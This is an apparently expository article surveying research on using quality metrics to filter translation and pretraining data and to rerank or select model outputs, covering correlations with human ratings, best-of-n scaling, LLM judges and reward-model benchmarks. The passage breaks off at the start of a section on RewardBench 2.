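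The two metrics had only moderate segment-level correlations with MQM ratings, between 0.38 and 0.51. The top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the top-scoring half of the data with a metric that has a correlation of 0.4 would raise average quality by about a third of a standard deviation. That was evidently enough to matter across tens of millions of sentences. But the correlations were a poor guide to which metric filters better. CometKiwi had the higher correlation on English–German (0.43 against 0.38), but BleurtQE produced the better model, even as measured by COMET, which is closely related to CometKiwi.

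Peter and colleagues did not have human raters judge the final models, but the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF showed the same trend, so a bias shared by neural metrics can't be the whole explanation. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) gives further support. Its models fine-tuned on QE-filtered data beat those fine-tuned on random samples on most metrics, and filtering with CometKiwi helped in every language pair. However, the filtering metric and related metrics gave inflated scores to models trained on the data it selected, which made it hard to tell which filter was best.

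Peter and colleagues exposed the weaknesses of QE filtering by mixing artificial noise into the English–German data. For each kind of noise, they set the threshold at the median score, so a filter that assigned scores at random would keep half of the noisy pairs. Bicleaner AI kept no pairs in the wrong language, and none in which both sides were the same sentence. BleurtQE kept 44% of the wrong-language pairs. Of the pairs with a copied sentence, it kept 48% or 64%, depending on which side the sentence came from, so in one of the two cases it did worse than chance. BleurtQE is built on a multilingual model, which can process many languages but receives no information about which one the developer wants. Translation systems rarely leave whole sentences untranslated, so correlations with ratings of their output do little to reveal this failure.

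BleurtQE was better than Bicleaner AI at filtering out subtler faults. Web corpora contain many sentences made from templates, and automatic alignment often pairs the wrong ones. Bicleaner AI accepted "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm" paired with a German sentence about flights from Tallinn to Friedrichshafen, but BleurtQE rejected the pair. BleurtQE also rejected text that was awkward in both languages.

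But it also removed many Bible verses, probably because of their archaic style. A human rater might well mark down that style in a modern translation, so the metric was arguably scoring the verses as it had been trained to on human ratings. Those ratings do not measure whether a translation model is better off without Bible verses in its training data.

The two kinds of filter catch different faults, so Peter and colleagues recommend running a conventional noise filter on raw web data first, then a QE metric. Each filter needs its own threshold. When they kept only the pairs that both filters ranked in their top half, about a third of the corpus remained, and the models did slightly worse than with BleurtQE alone.

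### Documents that people call good

For translation, better-rated data have generally trained better models. The strongest evidence against assuming this elsewhere comes from the text used to pretrain language models. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed that keeps the training recipe fixed and changes only the dataset, so any difference between two models comes from the data. Its main measure, CORE, is average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

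Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI labelled 499 web documents as good or bad, with three people labelling each document. Their instructions were to judge how useful a document would be for training a language model, rather than whether it was good writing in general, and included a list of the evaluation tasks. A noodle recipe was an example of a good document, and the dial-in details of a church prayer line were an example of a bad one. The annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time on average, and the majority vote became the label.

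Li and colleagues then compared how well various filters agreed with these labels and how well 1.4-billion-parameter models performed after training on the data each filter selected. They measured agreement by ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one, where 50% is chance. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to say whether a document would be helpful for training, agreed most with the annotators, with an ROC-AUC of about 82%. However, training on its data produced a CORE score of only about 28.5, while data from several filters built with fastText, a simple classifier that relies on words and word pairs, produced scores above 31. The fastText filters with the highest and lowest CORE scores agreed with the annotators almost equally, at about 73%.

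Agreement and accuracy had no visible relationship on most individual tasks. Filters that agreed more with the annotators seemed to do a little better on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, but worse on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD.

The study is small and doesn't fully separate the two ways a filter can fail. ROC-AUC covers the whole range of scores, but the filters kept only about the top 15% of documents. AskLLM could have achieved its high ROC-AUC by separating terrible documents from mediocre ones while ranking the best documents badly. Only about 75 of the 499 labelled documents would fall in the top 15%, too few to tell whether this happened. Filtering with AskLLM still helped somewhat, since a model trained without any such filter scored 27.5. The study does rule out using overall agreement with annotators to choose between filters of this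 kind.

Li and colleagues suggest that people may select documents that are too alike, but their other results offer little support for this explanation. An annotator sees one document at a time, and might approve ten thousand good recipes even if the model would learn little after the first thousand. However, a method that removes documents with similar content slightly lowered the CORE score, from 27.5 to 27.1. Their best dataset also still had many near-duplicates, and a stricter procedure for removing them would have cut 85% of its documents.

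Choosing what counted as a good document for the classifier made more difference. A fastText filter learns from positive examples, which the developer picks, and negative examples, which are usually random web pages. With models of 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents each time and changed only the positive examples:

| Positive examples | CORE |
|---|---|
| Instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |
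| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The filter that looked for forum-style explanations performed best by a wide margin, even though most people would probably rate an encyclopaedia article above a forum post. Adding a blend of respected sources (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and technical questions) directly to a weakly filtered web dataset raised its CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9, but adding the same blend to the best-filtered dataset lowered its score from 31.1 to 29.9.

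Fang and colleagues had already found something similar with images in *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), where a standard test of a model failed to predict its value as a filter. They filtered pairs of images and captions with models that score how well a caption fits its image. Such models are usually ranked by their accuracy at classifying photographs in the ImageNet benchmark, but a filter whose ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower than another's selected equally good training data. The quality of the filter's own training data was a better guide. This is a parallel case more than a replication, because ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure agreement with people about captions.

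### Why classifier filters work

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against a common explanation for the success of filters like the fastText one, that they find web pages resembling the positive examples. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, using several high-quality sets as positive examples. Stricter selection mostly raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the selected pages were also closer to the high-quality set, the models should have become better at predicting that set's text. For most sets, their predictions improved at first and then got worse, and with the strictest filters some models did worse than one trained on unfiltered data.

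The reason lies in what the classifier estimates. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_high(x) / (p_high(x) + p_web(x))

where p_high and p_web are the document's probabilities under the high-quality set and the web. Suppose that biographies make up 10% of the high-quality set and 20% of the web, while step-by-step explanations make up 2% and 0.5%. Treating each type as a single document, biographies score 10/30 = 0.33 and explanations 2/2.5 = 0.80. The filter prefers explanations, although biographies are five times as common in the high-quality set. What it rewards is being unlike the rest of the web, so it discards the more ordinary part of the high-quality set along with the ordinary part of the web.

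Nait Saada and colleagues divided a high-quality set into ten parts by classifier score and found that the top-scoring parts were closest to the ARC-Easy questions. They also used a classifier to select the 20% of a web corpus nearest to a set of instruction data, which gave them a high-quality set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached an accuracy of 50.1%. They then used the set as positive examples for a second classifier, and training on the top 1% of the web corpus by its scores raised accuracy to 53.8%.

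The scores also did not behave like a general scale of quality. If they had, one might expect cleaner data to be easier to learn from, so that training on it would help even with dirtier text. Nait Saada and colleagues saw this effect, which they call data-conditioning, when they made data dirtier by shuffling the words of some documents. Models trained on less shuffled data often predicted heavily shuffled data better than models trained on heavily shuffled data did. Data ranked by a quality classifier did not show this pattern. The researchers conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity in style or subject, and that its main use is to make the training data more like the evaluations. A developer who chooses the positive examples therefore also chooses what the model will be good at. For example, when the positive examples were mathematical web pages, accuracy on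 the science questions fell once the filter became very strict.

### Filters validated against people

Human labels can still help build a filter. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes JQL, a method for filtering web text in many languages. The researchers measured how well language models' ratings correlated with human ratings, chose the best models, and trained small, efficient models to imitate them. The resulting filters produced better training data than the heuristic rules behind an existing multilingual dataset.

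JQL shows that a filter chosen for its agreement with people can be a good one. It provides less evidence on whether higher agreement makes a filter better, because it compared learned filters with simple rules. Li and colleagues compared learned filters with each other, and agreement no longer indicated which was better. The two results are compatible if agreement with people identifies filters that don't work at all but does not rank those that do.

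Translation may also be a more favourable case. A translation model learns to produce the target side of its training pairs, so a mistranslation in the data is an example of the same kind of error that raters penalise in the output. The quality of a web page affects the quality of a language model much less directly, because the page is one of billions of training documents and developers judge the model by its answers to questions that the page may never mention.

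A filter's agreement with an established filter is no safer a guide to its usefulness than its agreement with people. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, filtered French web text with classifiers trained only on other languages. The scores of a classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan had a rank correlation of only 0.71 with those of the standard French classifier, but the models trained on the two classifiers' selections had the same average rank across benchmarks, with slightly lower accuracy for the first. A classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic had a correlation of 0.88, and its selection led to higher accuracy than the French classifier's. Turki and colleagues could not determine whether such classifiers detect good content or only formatting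 that their positive examples share in every language.

### Labelling the pool and setting a threshold

Testing should start with a sample from the pool that the filter will process, taken after any earlier cleaning steps. Labels from a public benchmark have a different base rate of faults from the pool, and often cover different kinds of fault. Annotators should have a definition of acceptable data that fits the use, such as "no major error" for translation, and more than one person should label at least part of the sample. If annotators agree only 71% of the time, as in Li and colleagues' study, some of the filter's apparent mistakes will be the annotators' mistakes.

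Estimating precision takes fewer labels than estimating recall. With 100 labelled examples from above the threshold and a true precision of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 4. Recall depends on the good examples the filter rejected, which can be rare. In the poorer of the two pools above, the filter rejects 590 examples, of which 30 are good, so a sample of 100 rejects would contain about five good ones. It is more efficient to divide the pool into bands by metric score, label a fixed number of examples from each band, and weight the results by band size. Any extra labels should go to the bands around the likely threshold, where they can change the decision.

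A developer can use such a sample to calculate precision, recall and the amount of data left at any threshold. It also helps to read what the filter accepts and rejects at the extremes, which is how Peter and colleagues found the missing Bible verses. Adding a few dozen copied or wrong-language sentences will show whether the filter misses them, as they found BleurtQE did. If a new crawl or language changes the pool, the developer should label a fresh sample before reusing the threshold.

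### Comparing filters with small training runs

A developer can use labels to rule out filters that plainly misjudge the data and to find a range of thresholds to try, but choosing among the remaining options takes training runs. Each run should use the same model, recipe and number of training tokens, and the comparison should include the unfiltered pool and a random subset of the same size as the filtered data. Without the random subset, the developer can't separate the benefit of better data from the effect of having less of it. The final evaluation should use the tasks that matter or human ratings, and for translation it should not rely on the metric used to filter the data.

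Small models are a reasonable guide to larger ones. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the datasets from ten curation methods and correlated the smaller models' results with those of 7-billion-parameter models:

| Parameters | GPU hours per run | Correlation with results at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 740 | 0.98 |

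A 7-billion-parameter run of the same kind takes 3,700 hours. A developer could try ten filters at the smallest size and the best three at 1.4 billion parameters in 980 hours in total, about a quarter of the time for one large run. But these correlations come from only ten methods, and a few very good or very bad ones could be making them much higher, as outlier systems do in translation contests. The correlations justify dropping the clear losers early, but not choosing between two nearly tied filters.

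When a small model scores near chance on a benchmark, similar scores are not evidence that two filters are equally good. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared two settings for removing duplicated text, which counted repeated runs of at least 5 or at least 13 words as duplicates. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. After 138 billion training tokens, the two settings scored 26.3% and 28.7% respectively, a gap that would be easy to dismiss. After twice as much training, they scored 32.5% and 44.3%. The longer runs also differed in how the data were split up for processing. CORE scores for the two settings stayed within a point of each other throughout, so they were little help in predicting the larger MMLU gap. The developer needs either a larger model or easier tasks on which a small model already does better than guessing.

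Small test runs can also mislead about how strict a filter should be. Keeping 10% of a pool of a trillion tokens leaves 100 billion. A test run of 10 billion tokens repeats no text, but a final run of 400 billion would go through the filtered data four times. The test therefore shows the benefit of a strict filter but not the harm from repetition. Li and colleagues avoided this by giving small runs smaller pools, with about 57 tokens in the pool for each training token at every scale. For languages with less text, repetition arises even in tests. When Turki and colleagues kept 10% of their Arabic data, they had to replicate it ten times to fill a run of 103 billion tokens. Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough data to avoid repetition in their experiments, so the gains they found from very strict filters may not hold where text is scarce.

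A small gap between two filters may be due to chance. On Chinese text, the multilingual classifier built by Turki and colleagues beat the Chinese-only one by 42.4% to 41.9% in average accuracy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs. If repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two single runs must differ by about 1.1 points before the gap is unlikely to be luck. Repeating the baseline a few times with different random seeds gives an estimate of this variation and takes little compute at the smallest size.

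Finally, a filter can score well because it keeps passages containing the test questions, especially if its positive examples look like exam questions. Li and colleagues checked for this by searching their best dataset for passages that matched questions and answers in MMLU and in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, then deleting those passages and training again. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, so leaked questions did not explain the filter's advantage.

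## Choosing and testing a metric for picking the best of several outputs

A reranker needs no threshold, but it has to put the best output first. A metric can order most of a pool of outputs correctly and still put the wrong one first, so tests for this use evaluate only the output the metric picks.

### Re-ranking precision

Perrella and colleagues tested metrics as both filters and rerankers on the same human ratings. Their measure for reranking, re-ranking precision, is the share of a metric's top-ranked translations of a source sentence that humans also rank top, averaged over all source sentences. For example, if a metric gives its highest score to two translations of a sentence and only one of them has the best human score, the precision for that sentence is 1/2.

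On Chinese–English data from 2023, with 15 translations of each source, precision ranged from 30% to 43%. An ensemble version of xCOMET did best, closely followed by GEMBA-MQM. The translations picked by the best metrics had an average MQM score of about −2.5, or two and a half minor errors each, whereas the translations that humans ranked top averaged −0.67.

The second comparison is more useful, because precision counts every miss equally. If the best translation is flawless, a metric that picks one with a misplaced comma loses as much precision as a metric that picks gibberish. But even a perfect metric could not eliminate the whole 1.8-point gap, because human ratings contain mistakes, and the highest of 15 ratings will often belong to a translation whose annotator overlooked an error.

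### MBR decoding against QE reranking

Perrella and colleagues also compared the two main ways of reranking translations, QE metrics and MBR decoding, which uses a reference-based metric with the other candidates as references. Reference-based metrics picked better translations than QE metrics when given human references. They mostly did worse with the other candidates as references, but still tended to beat QE metrics. MetricX-23-XL, for instance, beat its own QE version this way in all three language pairs. From Chinese into English, the other candidates worked better than the human references, which were unusually poor.

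Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that this test differs from real use in two ways that limit the result. The test had 12 to 15 candidates per source, while developers often sample hundreds. Each candidate also came from a different system, while in real use they usually all come from one.

The second difference could matter a lot for MBR decoding, which favours the consensus of the pool. If one model mistranslates a legal term in 70 of its 100 samples, the mistranslation is the consensus. Fifteen separately built systems are less likely to share the mistake, so the test may overstate how well MBR decoding works on samples from a single model.

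Human evaluations of samples from a single model support reranking. In 2022, teams led by Freitag and by Fernandes had people rate the output of MBR decoding and QE reranking, though the cost limited them to a few metrics. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) report in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that Freitag's raters preferred translations selected by MBR decoding with BLEURT to ordinary output, provided the translation model was strong enough. BLEURT also clearly outperformed metrics that count overlapping words. Automatic scores were less consistent. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* notes that data filtering usually raised both neural and overlap metrics, whereas Fernandes's team found that the two did not improve together under MBR decoding.

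### The share of the possible gain

A developer also needs to know how much of the available improvement a metric delivers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures this as recovery:

recovery = (quality of the evaluator's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over all inputs. Recovery is 0 if the evaluator does no better than chance and 1 if it always finds the best candidate. Under the idealised best-of-n formula, recovery equals the within-source correlation, because a perfect metric has a correlation of 1 and everything else in the formula cancels.

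Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many developers would find acceptable. But choosing the answers GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

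Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, a little above the recovery. The judge's coarse scores added to the problem. It could use any number up to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores about two-thirds of the time.

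Asking the judge to compare answers directly removed most of these ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Where separate scores had tied but one answer was better according to the reference, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell answers apart even after giving them equal scores. These figures somewhat overstate the performance of both methods, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of direct comparison was also less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates.

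### LLM judges in the JETTS benchmark

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, measured the improvement from LLM judges against a tougher baseline than a random pick. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers ten judges from 2024 or earlier, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and eight models that generate answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following. It has three tasks:

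- **Reranking:** The model writes ten answers and the judge picks one. Nine of the answers are random samples, and one is the greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the most probable next word at every step.
- **Step-level beam search:** The model writes ten versions of the first line of a solution. The judge keeps the best five, the model continues each of them in two ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. The judge then picks one.
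- **Critique-based refinement:** The judge criticises the greedy answer and the model revises it, up to nine times. The judge then picks one of the versions.

For the first two tasks, Zhou and colleagues report normalised helpfulness:

helpfulness = (judge's picks − greedy answers) / (best candidates − greedy answers)

A score of 1 means that the judge always picked the best candidate, and 0 means that its picks were no better than the greedy answer, which needs neither sampling nor a judge. Random picks in the reranking task scored −0.193 because sampled answers were worse on average than greedy ones. On these averages, a judge would need a recovery of about 16% (0.193/1.193) to match the greedy answer. A judge with a recovery of 10% would beat random picking but still make the system worse than if it used the greedy answer.

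| Evaluator | Reranking | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Process reward model (7B) | – | 0.195 |
| Random pick | −0.193 | −0.139 |

All ten judges beat random picks at reranking, but four were worse than the greedy answer. Two of the largest judges beat the best reward model. In beam search, none of the judges matched a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters, which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution.

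Judges helped most with instruction following and less with mathematics, and they mostly made results worse in coding. In mathematics, judges about a tenth the size of the model that wrote the answers made results worse on average, and no judge reliably beat picking the most common final answer.

Judges helped with instruction following on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer followed the instructions. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may therefore reflect preferences common to language models.

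Zhou and colleagues, like Landesberg, found that comparing answers in pairs usually worked better than scoring them one at a time. Scoring each of ten answers from 1 to 5 often left several tied for first place, and sometimes all ten. But comparing every pair takes 45 judgements for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred, while scoring them individually takes only one per answer.

Refinement did not beat the better of two simpler options, the greedy answer and reranking, with any of the six judges that could write critiques. The critiques often praised answers that contained real mistakes, or led the model to rewrite correct answers for reasons of style.

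Zhou and colleagues recommend using a judge's reranking score to predict how well it will do in beam search, which takes far more computation to test. Across the ten judges, average scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.91. Without the three 70-billion-parameter judges, which lead on both tasks, the correlation falls to about 0.73. Reranking scores are therefore good enough to rule out weak judges, but a developer choosing between similar ones should test them in beam search.

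JETTS also distinguished between judges that score similarly on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. The two sizes of Skywork-Critic differed by only 4 percentage points in accuracy on that benchmark. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one from differences in style, which are fewer among samples from a single model.

### Errors that selection exposes

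A metric that misses certain errors may do little harm when it scores ordinary output, because those errors are rare there. Using the metric to select outputs makes the errors more common among those chosen. If it barely penalises a wrong number, a candidate with a wrong number can be chosen for small advantages elsewhere. Amrhein and Sennrich used this effect to find metrics' weaknesses. They trained German–English translation models in both directions, sampled 100 translations of each sentence and chose among them using MBR decoding with different metrics.

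With COMET as the metric, the chosen translations often contained wrong numbers and names. In one example, a musician who left a band in 1970 left it in 1980 according to the translation that COMET favoured. Amrhein and Sennrich extracted the numbers from every source and translation and checked the mismatches by hand to exclude legitimate rewordings, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". These are the shares of numbers that were genuinely wrong:

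| Metric used for selection | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET (2020) | 7.2% |
| COMET (2021) | 16.6% |

They then changed single details in a correct translation and measured how much its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. Changes to ordinary nouns lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changes to names by 0.068 and changes to numbers by 0.037. Replacing the samples with human references made COMET more sensitive to all three, but noun changes still lowered the score most and number changes least, so the use of samples as references does not explain COMET's lower sensitivity to names and numbers.

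An earlier test in the 2021 WMT contest did not reveal the problem, because COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. In a real pool of outputs, however, no candidate is perfect, so the metric has to rank translations with different errors.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 added examples that contained wrong numbers or names and had lower scores. Selecting outputs with the strongest retrained version led to fewer wrong numbers than with the original, but still more than with BLEU. Its average system-level correlation with human ratings stayed within 0.006 of the original's, so a developer comparing the two versions by correlation would have seen almost no difference, even though the retrained one was clearly safer for selection.

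Newer versions are not necessarily safer. The outputs selected by the 2021 COMET contained more than twice as many wrong numbers as those selected by the 2020 version. Amrhein and Sennrich tested nothing later, so their results don't show whether current metrics have the same weakness. A developer can test any metric the same way by counting the numbers in its chosen outputs that differ from the source, then doing the same for the model's ordinary output and comparing the two counts.

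Other blind spots remained. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations. Their models were poor at translating from English into Icelandic, and the chosen translations often mixed in other languages such as Chinese. As the number of samples grew, several newer neural metrics gave the chosen translations higher scores. Only BLEU and chrF++ scores fell, and they did so for every model except the largest.

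### More samples with an imperfect selector

For languages the models knew well, Tan and colleagues found large gains. Four bilingual annotators scored English–Japanese translations of 50 segments from 0 to 100, with these averages:

| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
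| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Smaller models gained most, as the best-of-n formula would predict if their samples varied more in quality. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 samples and then fell slightly, so a small fall in overlap metrics does not prove that selection has started to make outputs worse.

The annotators saw only the two extremes, so their scores cannot show whether quality peaked earlier. Automatic scores suggest that most of the gain came early. For English-to-Chinese translation, eight samples gave 67% to 73% of the MetricX improvement that 1,024 samples gave, across the four model sizes with reported results. The formula predicts 44%, so the gains flattened faster than they would if the correlation were constant.

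With some evaluators, accuracy eventually falls. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few samples, the average scores of the two groups mostly decide this. With many samples, both maxima come from the extremes, and the group with the wider spread of scores wins. If scores in each group follow a normal distribution, there are four cases:

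| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls |

Going from one sample to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Ranking accuracy on a problem therefore predicts the gain from a second sample well, but it gives no information about the highest scores, which matter when n is large.

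In the second case, the turning point is roughly where the two expected maxima meet:

n* ≈ exp[(difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones and have a standard deviation of 1. The predicted turning point, n*, is about 23 if the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.4, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change n* by several orders of magnitude.

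Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score existing sets of 10,000 answers per mathematics or coding problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a wider spread. This combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as the number of answers to choose from grows. In the experiments, accuracy sometimes kept improving slowly, sometimes levelled off and sometimes declined.

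They also proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to a problem's scores, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct answers, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. For a reward model with frequent declines in accuracy, the rule improved accuracy on the affected datasets and used fewer samples. It did not help where accuracy was still rising. Its assumption that the higher-scoring group is correct is also false if the model never solves the problem.

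An evaluator that only accepts or rejects, such as a set of unit tests for code, has a fixed ceiling instead of a turning point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives it for a system that submits a random accepted answer and fails if there is none. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, t the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts, and f the share of incorrect ones it accepts. The probability that a sample is accepted is s = tp + f(1 − p), and:

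success with n samples = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so success approaches tp/s, which is the evaluator's precision. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| Samples | At least one is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 69% |

On a harder problem with p = 0.02, the same evaluator has a ceiling of only 16% because of the low base rate, as in data filtering.

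For the same reason, an answer accepted after many rejections deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first try. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) studied this in mathematics, where developers sample repeatedly to find an answer the evaluator accepts, then train on it. If an evaluator accepts 1% of wrong answers and only one sample in 50 overall on some problem, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Human experts confirmed that accepted answers were wrong more often when more samples had been needed, while LLM judges underestimated how often they were wrong.

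Using more judges does not always raise the highest accuracy that selection can reach. Iyengar compared a single judgement with a majority vote of nine, drawing the judge for each judgement at random from a set of eight. With 16 candidates, the majority vote raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It made almost no difference on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the majority often repeated the mistake. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rises only if voting increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of incorrect answers.

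The best selector also depended on the task. Weaver scores answers by combining many evaluators. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% from a single judgement.

### Testing the metric on the system that will use it

Because these results differ so much, a developer should test the metric on samples from the model that will use it, with the same prompts and sampling settings. A small pool of outputs for each of several hundred typical inputs is enough to start. People then rate or rank every output without seeing the metric's scores. Each pool should also include the output the model would produce without reranking, since the selected output has to be better than that one.

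One set of ratings can show how quality changes with n up to the size of the pool. Sort the m candidates by metric score, with the highest first. In a random subset of n of them, the probability that the metric picks the candidate in position j is:

C(m − j, n − 1) / C(m, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For subsets of four from a pool of eight, the first five positions have probabilities of 50%, 29%, 14%, 6% and 1%. Suppose that the human scores, in the metric's order, are 70, 85, 60, 90, 55, 65, 50 and 45. Weighting them by these probabilities gives the expected quality of the metric's pick, and sorting them by human score first gives the best possible result:

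| n | Metric's pick | Best possible | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 | – |
| 2 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 69% |
| 4 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 47% |
| 8 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 20% |

In this pool, the metric helps most with four samples and less with eight, because it gives its highest score to a mediocre output. One pool is weak evidence, so the developer should average the first two columns over all inputs before calculating recovery. Landesberg's 95% confidence interval for recovery with 5,000 prompts was about 2 percentage points either side of the estimate. With similar data, it would be about 7 points either side for 500 prompts and about 11 for 200, so a small test can identify a useless metric but cannot distinguish between two similar ones.

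If the developer uses the same human ratings to pick the best candidate and to measure its quality, ratings that are too high by chance inflate the possible gain and make recovery look too low. A second annotator can rate the candidates that the first one ranked top, and the developer can use those second ratings to calculate the best possible result.

The test then has to be repeated at the intended n, because results from small pools may not hold for larger ones. Iyengar's method, which fits a model of the evaluator to a small labelled sample, came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available plan for allocating the sampling budget. But when a software agent submitted its highest-scoring attempt, the method's forecasts for larger n were off by 3.3 points on average, twice the error of simple curve fitting.

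Rating every candidate at a large n would be too expensive, since 200 inputs with n = 100 would take 20,000 ratings. With 600 ratings, people can instead compare three outputs for each input, in random order and without labels: the metric's pick from 100 samples, its pick from eight, and the output without reranking. If the pick from 100 is no better than the pick from eight, the extra samples are a waste. This test can't measure recovery at n = 100, because nobody has identified the best of the 100 samples, but it does measure the gain over the output without reranking, which is what users will notice. For problems with checkable answers, a program can label all the samples and show how the quality of the metric's pick changes with n.

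The developer should also check the outputs picked from the larger pool for specific errors, such as changed numbers and names, mixed languages or unusual length, and count them to see whether they become more common as n grows. The average rating can rise even while a rare but serious error becomes more frequent.

A metric needs to be tested again when the model generating the outputs changes. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original unit tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Most of the 19 reward models in the same study also gave higher scores to a stronger model's wrong answers than to a weaker model's. Adjusting the reward models' acceptance threshold for each generating model removed the difference, but unit tests have no such threshold.

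## Whether accuracy on preference pairs predicts the trained model

A reward model scores the answers that a policy writes during training, but its developers usually measure its ranking accuracy on a benchmark of answers from other models. Developers tend to pick a reward model near the top of such a benchmark. Several research groups have tested whether this is a good way to choose by training policies with different evaluators and comparing the results.

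### One benchmark score, two uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both best-of-n and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. Many older benchmarks borrow prompts from the tests that researchers later use to grade the trained policy, which can inflate the apparent link between benchmark accuracy and the policy's performance.

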